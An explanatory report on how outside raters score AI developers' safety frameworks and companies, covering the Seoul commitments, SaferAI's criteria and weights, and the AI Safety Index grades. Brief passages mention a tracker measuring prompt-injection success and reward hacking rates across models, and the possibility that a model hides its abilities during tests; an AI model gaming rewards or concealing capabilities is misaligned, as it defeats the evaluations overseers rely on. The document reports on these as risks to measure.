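# Ratings of AI developers' safety frameworks, and whether they raise safety practice

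## What safety frameworks are and who grades them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with making biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Examples of such policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Since 2024, a handful of outside organisations and individuals with no formal power over the companies have scored the policies or the developers behind them. These raters publish their scores because they expect publicity to push companies towards safer practice. It is hard to establish whether this works, because developers also respond to new laws, their rivals and their own test results.

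### What a framework contains

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates frameworks, divides them into four parts, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Risk identification covers the dangers a developer will look for and how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the developer will accept and what it will measure to know when it is near that limit. Risk treatment is the set of safeguards. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, combines the first two parts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine elements. The choice of division matters little.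 In each case, the central rule is that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have a certain protection in place.

OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. In Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which METR excerpts, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can meaningfully help novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a novice could have found then does not meet the threshold.

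OpenAI then has to find out whether a given model has crossed this threshold, but no test measures "meaningful help" directly. METR describes the usual substitutes. Biology experts design questions, and evaluators compare the model's long answers with those of human experts. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it also ran uplift trials, which look at how much access to the model helps novices, and checked how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen. The developer then has to judge what the results show. OpenAI concluded that systems such as its deep research tool, before it added safeguards, were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. If evaluators prompt a model poorly, it looks weaker than it is and doesn't trigger the threshold, which is why seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include an intention to draw out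 a model's full abilities.

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model, and suitable security controls while it is still developing it. SaferAI lists fine-tuning (further training of the model), filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of use among the safeguards against misuse. Security controls mainly protect the weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run.

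If the safeguards are missing, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model. The next level up, "Critical", includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A promise to stop training or deployment until the required safeguards exist is called a pause commitment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

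Much of this chain depends on the word "sufficiently". To link the steps more closely, Stelling and colleagues propose that a developer first state its risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm it is prepared to accept. It would then pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection, and explain why that pairing keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerance, and most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided firmer pledges to pause unilaterally.

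### The Seoul pledge and who met it

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Both companies acted voluntarily, and rivals could decline to do the same.

The first collective promise came on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, where the UK government and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, lists seven large technology companies among the signers: Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Samsung Electronics. The other nine were Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, OpenAI, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on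 severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework would define thresholds at which a risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be "intolerable", and explain how the company had chosen them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. Their approaches "may evolve", as long as they give their reasons in public. A developer that later softens its framework has therefore not necessarily broken the pledge; that depends on what it changed and what reasons it gave.

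Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. On 19 February, after the deadline had passed, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every component of their commitments.

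By the end of 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Magic and Nvidia had joined late, and the other ten were among the original sixteen. When SaferAI checked, six companies had pledged but not published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of who has published, has the same six and also covers the two remaining signers. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI. On a strict reading, then, eight of the twenty had not kept their pledge. An older copy of METR's list still has Nvidia among the missing, so a company that has not published may be late rather than refusing.

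Little had changed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. It advised Mistral to publish "a full safety framework and governance structure", so Mistral may already have a partial one. The institute's panel gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks. The institute does not grade the other four, which METR still listed as having no published framework in December 2025. Two large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments and have no published framework either.

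### The raters

People have been scoring companies' written safety policies for about as long as safety frameworks have existed. In one early exercise, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, fifteen researchers scored companies' policies from 0 to 2 on each of 42 practices that the UK government had recommended. Most ratings that people now cite come from SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch, which grade different things.

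SaferAI now grades only the framework, against 65 criteria. Its first edition, in 2024, covered every public document, including research papers and the system cards that developers issue with new models. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third of the twelve. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, uses a panel of seven outside experts to grade whole companies. Four of the 37 indicators concern frameworks, and the rest cover matters such as present-day harms, governance and how much a company tells the public.

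Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone and described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) as unincorporated and unfunded. He collected actions that developers could take to improve safety and scored some of the leading companies on whether they were taking them. In May 2025 he replaced the first scorecard with one he says he redid from scratch (*New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*). He stopped maintaining the site that September, so its percentages describe companies as they were in 2025.

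| Rating | Who runs it | What they grade | First edition | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI, a nonprofit | Published frameworks | 2024 | 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, with an expert panel | Whole companies; frameworks are one domain of six | November 2024 | Summer 2026 (July 2026) |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Companies' safety actions | April 2024 | May 2025; unmaintained since September 2025 |
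| Trackers of the Seoul pledge | The Midas Project; METR | Whether signers kept the pledge (Midas); who has published, with no grade (METR) | February 2025 (Midas) | December 2025 (METR) |

The Index had a summer edition in 2025 and a winter edition that December. No Winter 2026 edition had appeared by 2 December 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects, so the July grades are the current ones.

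A newer kind of rating tests the models themselves rather than company policies. In December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs 17 benchmarks on AI models, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in content that a model processes) better than any other model, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. But on reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task, Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, against 0.8% for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A framework score cannot show such a gap between two models from one company, because it rates a single document that covers both.

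### Why public grades might improve practice

Stelling and colleagues give the fullest account of why grading should help, building on a 2024 paper by Alaga and co-authors. They argue first that once one company commits to detailed capability thresholds or outside auditors, its rivals can no longer easily call such steps impractical or premature, and they have a text to copy. SaferAI calculates that a company would score 51% if it adopted, for every criterion, the best provision any of the twelve companies already has. It calls this figure the peer ceiling. The median company scores 18% and the best, Anthropic, 34%. However, even if each provision is feasible for some company, one company may not be able to carry out all of them at once, especially if it is small.

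The second route is reputation. A poor grade may hurt a company's standing with the people it wants to hire and the regulators it deals with. Scores on a fixed scale also let outsiders see when a company regresses. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company can protect its reputation by writing strong commitments it has little intention of keeping.

Graders can also tell a company what to fix. SaferAI gives a score, supporting quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 pairings of a company with a criterion. The Future of Life Institute lists changes that would raise each company's future grade "with relatively modest effort". For example, it tells OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the company's threat models. Such specific advice also makes it easier to test whether ratings work.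 If OpenAI made exactly that change soon after the advice, the rating would be a plausible cause. A vague improvement elsewhere in the framework would be much weaker evidence that the rating had an effect.

Finally, other people can act on the scores. Regulators may spot gaps that call for a rule, investors and business customers may see a risk they are taking on, and campaigners can cite the scores in public. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes his tracker will spark a "race to the top", in which developers raise their safety practice because rivals, or the outsiders who compare them, have raised the standard. Stelling and colleagues are more guarded, writing that whether the potential in the peer ceiling turns into improvement depends on factors beyond the scope of their paper, including competition and regulatory pressure.

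This account could be wrong in two places, and each raises a question to test. The first is whether scores changed practice. Evidence that they did would be a developer adding an evaluation or a safeguard after its score came out, with no likelier explanation than the score. A better document after a bad grade would not be enough. There are often other possible causes. For example, the Future of Life Institute itself notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

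The other question is whether frameworks converged on a common minimum, a set of provisions that nearly all of them contain. If the feasibility argument is right, good provisions should spread from the leaders to the rest. But frameworks can also converge by becoming weaker, as when four leading developers all soften their pause commitments.

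## Scoring a framework criterion by criterion

SaferAI scores a framework by marking it against small requirements and averaging the marks. Four dimensions each count for a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. These dimensions are divided into 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues derived the criteria from a 2025 paper by Campos and co-authors, which adapts risk management to AI from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

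Each criterion has a checklist of what the framework should contain. A scorer compares the company's text with the checklist and picks one of seven marks.

| Mark | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the subject |
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some detail, but sparse |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
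| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including edge cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The possible scores are closer together at the two ends of the scale, mainly so that scorers can separate a company that ignores a subject from one that barely mentions it. Companies' scores for how often they test their models cover most of the range. Anthropic got 100% because it sets the interval both in calendar time and in added computing power. Naver, a South Korean technology company, got 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. OpenAI got 0% because it doesn't commit to a regular interval.

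Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than hedged ones ("we may"), because a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arrives, and they can't do that if the company hasn't said what it will do. But each score combines how firm a commitment is with how much it covers. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its critical thresholds, but doesn't address withdrawing a model that people already use. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Both got 50% for their pause commitments, although OpenAI's is a much firmer commitment to stop.

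For a few criteria, a company can earn full credit in either of two ways. For example, if it has outsiders rigorously verify its safeguards, it doesn't also need to describe strong checks of its own.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between companies, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Everyone involved was an author on the paper, which doesn't report how often they initially disagreed. The main protection against error is the published reasoning for each score, which a company or critic can dispute.

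### From one sentence to a total

One of the 65 criteria is that a company define its risk tolerance at least in words. To meet it, the framework must state a clear and explicit tolerance for each area of risk. The tolerance can be a number, such as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons, or a described scenario.

xAI's framework sets its threshold at more than a hundred deaths, or damage above $1 billion, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. This is explicit and measurable, but it covers only misuse. xAI sets no tolerance for loss of control, a danger that it discusses elsewhere in the same framework. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50%. The remedy follows from the checklist: xAI would have to add a tolerance for loss of control, for example by describing an incident that it would treat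 as unacceptable.

Meta scored higher, at 75%, because it lists catastrophic outcomes for each area of risk, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms, and it explicitly declines to set a tolerance for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

xAI's 50% then passes through several layers of averaging. Two companion criteria require the company to attach probabilities to its tolerance and to express it entirely in numbers. xAI has 0% for both. The three criteria count equally, so it gets 17% for defining a tolerance. It also has 0% for the process by which it chose the tolerance, which counts for a fifth of this part, and that brings the mark for setting a tolerance down to 13%. Setting a tolerance makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension.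 The other 65% is for turning the tolerance into thresholds and safeguards, where xAI has 25%. Its score for the dimension is therefore 0.35 × 13 + 0.65 × 25, or about 21%.

The last step is to take the unweighted average of the four dimension scores. xAI scores (22 + 21 + 5 + 16) / 4 = 16%, and Anthropic, the highest scorer, gets (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34%. The sentence about deaths and damage in xAI's framework contributes about 1.2 of the company's 16 points.

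The example also gives an idea of how much judgement scoring involves. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Like xAI, it gives no probability, yet it got 10% on the companion criterion about probabilities and xAI got 0%. It's hard to see what justifies the difference, but it changes the total by only about a fifth of a point. Errors of this size matter little unless they all run in the same direction.

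### What the weights do

SaferAI chose the weights based on how important it thinks each criterion is for managing risk. One odd result is that a typical criterion in risk identification counts for more than twice as much as one in risk treatment or governance. Each dimension gets a quarter of the total, but risk identification has only nine criteria, while risk treatment has 21 and governance has 20.

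Multiplying the weights together gives each criterion's share of the total score. Explaining why the framework leaves out certain risks is worth 5%. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short is worth 3.25%. A promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, which none of the twelve companies makes, is worth 0.19%.

Given these shares, a company can give up one of its most important promises with little change to its total or its rank. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026 Anthropic released a new version without its promise to pause unilaterally. If SaferAI cut Anthropic's mark for halting development from 50% to zero and changed nothing else, the total would fall by about 1.6 points, and Anthropic would still be in the top two.

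Weighting the four dimensions equally also affects the ranking. Without governance, OpenAI averages 33% and Anthropic 29%, so they swap places. G42, the Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, drops from third to fifth. Governance arguably deserves this much weight, since a good threshold is of little use if a chief executive can ignore it. Readers who disagree can use the four dimension scores instead of the total.

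### The twelve results

Eight of the twelve companies score 20% or less, and Cohere comes last with 8%.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
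| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

These figures describe the frameworks in 2025, before Anthropic's revision of February 2026. They are also imprecise, since the paper's appendix and results chapter differ by as much as four points within a dimension (OpenAI's governance score is 35% in one and 39% in the other). Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is too small to be meaningful. OpenAI would have come first if the scorers had raised its score for explaining its exclusions by a single step, from 50% to 75%.

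Because only frameworks are scored, some companies also get no marks for things they have done. In 2022 Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Its framework doesn't include the practice, so it gets 0% for identifying unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues defend this by arguing that a research paper may describe an experiment the company has dropped, whereas a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something. They add that companies publish very different amounts of other material, so counting it would favour large companies.

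### Calculating the peer ceiling

SaferAI calculates the peer ceiling by applying the usual weights to the best mark on each criterion. The results chapter gives ceilings of 47% for identification, 28% for analysis, 54% for treatment and 75% for governance, which average 51%.

The paper's abstract, however, gives the ceiling as 54%, which appears to be correct. The two figures differ only in the ceiling for risk analysis. The results chapter gives this as 28%, which is OpenAI's score and the highest of any single company in that dimension. The ceiling could only be that low if OpenAI had the best mark on every criterion, but Meta defines its risk tolerance better and G42 has much clearer thresholds for security. Applying the weights to the best marks in the appendix gives 39%, as in the paper's executive summary. The overall ceiling is then (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4 = 54%, three times the median.

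| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The governance gap is so wide because each good provision appears in at least one company's framework but rarely in more than two. G42 is the only company with a formal risk committee at management level. OpenAI has a strong advisory group, and only OpenAI and Naver describe a board committee that can decide on risk. Only Anthropic has a senior officer responsible for the framework, with duties set out in detail, and the median company has no such officer.

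Within risk treatment, the companies' scores differ most on security. Amazon scores 74% because it spends nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses. xAI scores 0% for writing only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". The highest scores for safeguards against loss of control are much lower, and the median is 6%.

The largest part of the gap in risk identification comes from how companies choose which known risks to cover and explain the ones they leave out. OpenAI leads with 63%, partly because it divides loss of control into separate dangers, while most companies don't justify their exclusions. Most of the rest comes from risk modelling, in which a company works out step by step how a model could lead to a disaster. Meta publishes threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome it lists, and xAI describes five steps in making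 a biological or chemical weapon, but most frameworks have nothing comparable. Even the leaders do badly in risk analysis. No company scores above 10% for stating a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum success rate for attackers.

### Missing will or missing methods

Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance and risk analysis score low for different reasons. Banking, aviation and nuclear power have long used risk committees, risk officers and internal audits, so AI companies can copy them. They call this an adoption problem. In risk analysis, they think mature practices may not exist yet, which makes it an innovation problem. The distinction matters to raters because public pressure can get a company to copy a rival's audit clause, but it can't produce a method that hasn't been developed.

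The claim about governance holds up fairly well even when the ceiling is recalculated from only the five companies that Stelling and colleagues class as leading in capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Using the appendix marks, the governance ceiling for those five is still about 65%, more than three times the median. This check matters because the best mark on 24 of the 65 criteria belongs to a company outside that group, and a company with weaker models may never have to act on what it wrote.

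It is harder to tell whether companies lack these practices or have just not written them down. Microsoft and Amazon score 24% and 22%, but they are large corporations with established governance and may well have audit and risk functions that their frameworks barely describe. If so, they could improve their scores by describing those functions more fully, without changing how they make decisions.

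The claim about risk analysis is weaker, because the ceiling can be low even when methods exist. The ceiling for identifying unknown risks is just 10%. Researchers have published ways to do this, and OpenAI's first framework promised a team for it, but companies left these methods out.

Much of the risk analysis dimension also depends more on decisions than on science. Without any new technique, a company can decide how much risk it will accept, ask regulators and the public for their views, and explain why its tolerance is looser than the norm in aviation. Yet no company scores above 10% for consultation, and all twelve score 0% for explaining departures from other industries' norms. A company with full marks for setting a tolerance and zero for everything else would score 35% for the whole dimension, more than any of the twelve scores now.

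Some evidence also suggests that a company had already written a numerical tolerance. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a sheet from that July that uses largely the same criteria, gives one company 75% for a tolerance that includes probabilities and 50% for one expressed entirely in numbers. The company appears to be xAI, judging by the column order in a companion sheet, the institute's *Risk Identification* (2025). In the later paper, xAI has 0% for both. Either of two changes could explain the fall, because xAI had replaced its framework in August and the criteria had changed from covering "most" risks to covering all. But if a scorer could give 75% for a tolerance that includes probabilities, the state of the science did not stop the other companies from writing one.

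The same goes for measurable safeguard standards. Gray Swan already measures how often attackers succeed against released models, so a developer could commit to keeping that rate below a stated figure.

Nobody is yet good at showing that a particular set of safeguards keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance. A developer would need to estimate the likelihood that someone will use its model to cause mass deaths despite the safeguards, and there is no record of such events to estimate from. Google DeepMind comes closest, with a score of 50%, because it gives reasons for matching certain levels of security to certain abilities, but no company demonstrates that its pairings are adequate. The authors are right that the methods for doing this are missing. Companies could do considerably better on the rest of the dimension with existing methods.

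### A rubric with seven criteria

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers an alternative to SaferAI's design. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators, and graders give each criterion one of six grades, from A for "gold standard" to F for "substandard". The criteria fall into three groups, which assess whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can tell if both are true.

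The first group contains two criteria, credibility and robustness. To grade credibility, an expert asks whether there is a clear causal path from the framework's provisions to lower risk, whether evidence supports that path, and whether other experts find it convincing. For robustness, the expert looks for safety margins, safeguards that back each other up, stress tests of the framework, and regular revision. Each grade depends on how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort is proportionate to the stakes.

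The two designs differ most in how they score a detailed framework that wouldn't work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not its quality. A company could therefore score well by defining its capability thresholds exactly, even if it set them so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach them. A grader using the rubric would mark that framework down for credibility.

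Conversely, Alaga and colleagues point out that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. A framework consisting of only that promise would do badly under SaferAI's system because it would have no evaluation schedule, tiers of safeguards or risk committee, yet it might be safer than any framework now in force.

SaferAI's ratings have the advantage that other people can check them. Two readers can read the same sentence from xAI and agree that it doesn't mention loss of control. They are much less likely to agree on whether a causal path is credible. Alaga and colleagues concede that their criteria are hard to measure objectively, that scores may be inconsistent, and that few people have the expertise to give them. Their rubric contains no sample commitments, so a company with a C for robustness may not know what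 to change. It also gives all seven criteria equal weight, though Alaga and colleagues admit that the criteria are unlikely to be equally important.

How graders apply the rubric may matter as much as its contents. Alaga and colleagues suggest three methods: a survey of outside researchers, a Delphi study (in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and revise their grades), or an audit by someone with access to confidential documents and key staff. An audit could answer questions that SaferAI's scorers can't, such as whether a company does more than it has written down, but only if the company granted access. SaferAI needs only the published document and has scored twelve companies, whereas Alaga and colleagues proposed their rubric without applying it.

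Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that scores well on their 65 criteria to also score well on broader rubrics. Low scores may carry over, since a framework that hardly mentions a subject can't be credible about it. High scores are much less certain to, because a company can add every missing item on the checklist without improving its thresholds. A rater with enough money could use SaferAI's criteria to find out what a framework contains, then have a few experts grade only whether the main thresholds and safeguards would work.

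### Is the yardstick too strict?

One objection is that SaferAI holds a young industry to the standards of old ones. Aviation and nuclear power spent decades learning from accidents, while AI companies published their first safety frameworks only in 2023. The top score of 34% among twelve companies may therefore reflect a fault in the test.

Stelling and colleagues agree that low scores may be natural at this stage. They describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark, chosen to measure how far AI companies are from practices that would be standard elsewhere. Regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI developers as from other dangerous industries, and they need to know how much they are getting. Stelling and colleagues also argue that AI companies can't rely on learning from accidents the way airlines did. Some possible harms are irreversible or global, abilities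 may appear before anyone has built safeguards for them, and a model might hide what it can do during tests.

This is a good reason to use strict criteria, but not to read 18% like an exam mark, because the percentage only has meaning in relation to what the rater was looking for. In the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's 2023 exercise, which used the UK government's 42 practices, Anthropic got 82% and Amazon 58%. SaferAI gives them 34% and 18%. The two exercises assessed different documents against different criteria, so the lower scores can't show that either company got worse.

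Whether strict scoring is fair also depends on what a framework is for. If its main purpose is to help a company work out its own methods, vague wording and postponed decisions are reasonable, and a strict score penalises honest uncertainty. If outsiders are supposed to hold the company to it, the same wording is a serious defect, because a promise that begins "we may consider" is hard to enforce. Lawmakers have increasingly taken the second view. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to submit frameworks that meet set criteria.

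The peer ceiling is a fairer standard than 100% for judging only what a company could reasonably have done by now, because every provision in it comes from a framework that some AI company has published. Measured against that ceiling, Anthropic has about 63% of the available marks, the median company has a third, and Cohere has 15%.

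## Grading a whole company by expert panel or by one analyst

In the AI Safety Index, an expert panel judges each area as a whole. A company can earn credit for thorough testing that its safety framework doesn't mention, and it can lose credit when its products cause harm. AI Lab Watch also looked at companies' conduct, but one analyst chose the criteria, set the weights and gave the scores.

### How the panel reaches a grade

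The Future of Life Institute picked nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition of its Index. It started from the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and considered which developers were still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral is the only European one. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, whose frameworks SaferAI scored, are not in the Index.

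The institute then sorts 37 indicators into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, uplift trials, outside testing, bug bounties |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The four dimensions that SaferAI uses |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling very capable AI, internal monitoring, safety research |
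| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure (one indicator) and whistleblowing (three) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary pledges, incident reports, lobbying |

Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April to fill gaps in their disclosures. Almost half the questions are about whistleblowing policies, and others cover whether outside testers have financial ties to the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

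The staff put everything into grading sheets that compare the companies indicator by indicator. The sheets also summarise the relevant laws in China, the European Union and three US states, so that reviewers don't mistake a different legal system for a lack of effort. Seven volunteer reviewers then give each company a letter grade for each domain, skipping any they don't know well.

The entries on biological and chemical weapons show how much the information available to reviewers varies between companies. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the sheet lists nine items, including 350 questions on solving problems in a virology laboratory, tests by outside evaluators and a bug bounty. For xAI's Grok 4.1, it lists five subjects that the company tested and records that xAI assigned the model no risk level. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, it has only "Not Mentioned".

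A reviewer weighs such entries against the other evidence in the domain and picks one letter grade. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, but OpenAI had disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. The institute has no rule for how much that should lower OpenAI's grade. Stelling and colleagues fix the weight of every criterion in advance, while each of the institute's reviewers decides which indicators matter most. The sheets do include a grading scale with absolute standards, so reviewers aren't supposed to grade companies relative to each other.

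The institute then converts the letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, and so on), averages the reviewers' scores within each domain, and finally averages the six domain scores with equal weight.

### The Summer 2026 grades

No company got an overall grade above C+.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall | Score |
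|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.47 |
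| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.33 |

Existential safety is the weakest domain. Reviewers found that none of the three leaders had an explicit strategy for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Those companies did better than the rest only because they publish more research and support outside researchers. One reviewer doubted that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would be enough even if it worked, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

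In the current harms domain, reviewers criticised companies with bad records even when their benchmark results were good. They faulted xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors, and Meta over a $375 million jury finding on children's safety. Incidents and military use are new indicators in this edition. The Future of Life Institute warns that the domain still misses many harms that are hard to count, such as AI's effects on education.

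### What the letters hide

Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The institute evidently averages the domain scores before rounding them to letters. If it rounded each score to the nearest letter, it would round up about as often as down. But all nine companies' published scores are higher than the averages of their letters, as they would be if the institute always rounded down.

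| Company | Average of the six letters | Published score | Letter in the Index | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | F | D- |
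| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | F | F |

The overall letter grades fit the same rule. A B- is worth 2.7, and Anthropic got a C+ with a score of 2.66. The report calls its list of values "grade boundaries", which suggests that a company must reach a letter's full value to get it, though the report doesn't state this. The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) also fit, with a C+ for 2.64 and an F for 0.62.

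The Future of Life Institute isn't entirely consistent in how it converts scores to letter grades. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the Summer 2026 table but a C+ in the text of the results chapter. Rounding to the nearest grade would give a C+. The institute's web page for the Index lists values only for letters without a plus or minus.

Rounding to the nearest letter grade would raise six of the nine overall grades by one step and leave only Mistral failing. One of the institute's main findings is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, but this depends on where the institute drew the line between an F and a D-.

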